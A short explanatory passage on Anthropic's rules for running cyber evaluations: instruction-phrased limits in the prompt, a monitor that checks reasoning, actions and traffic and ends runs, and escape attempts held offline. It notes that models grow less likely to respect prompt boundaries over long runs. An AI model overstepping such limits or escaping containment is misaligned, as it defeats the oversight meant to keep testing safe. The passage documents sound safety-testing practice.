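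The prompt has to list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It has to phrase these as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone has misconfigured the network. During each run, a monitor checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against these limits. If the model oversteps them, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

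The rules combine checks on parts with checks on the whole. An evaluator doesn't need to run the model to confirm that a task has a solution, but must run the model in its environment for the escape attempt. The monitor is necessary because the model becomes less likely to respect a boundary in the prompt during a long run, as Anthropic's replays showed. Telling the model to look for a way out is itself risky, so Anthropic wants the attempt to take place without internet access.

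Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally and has resumed outside cyber evaluations under them. The practices do not apply to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards, so a retailer that built its refund agent on one of those models would have to set its own rules for testing the agent.
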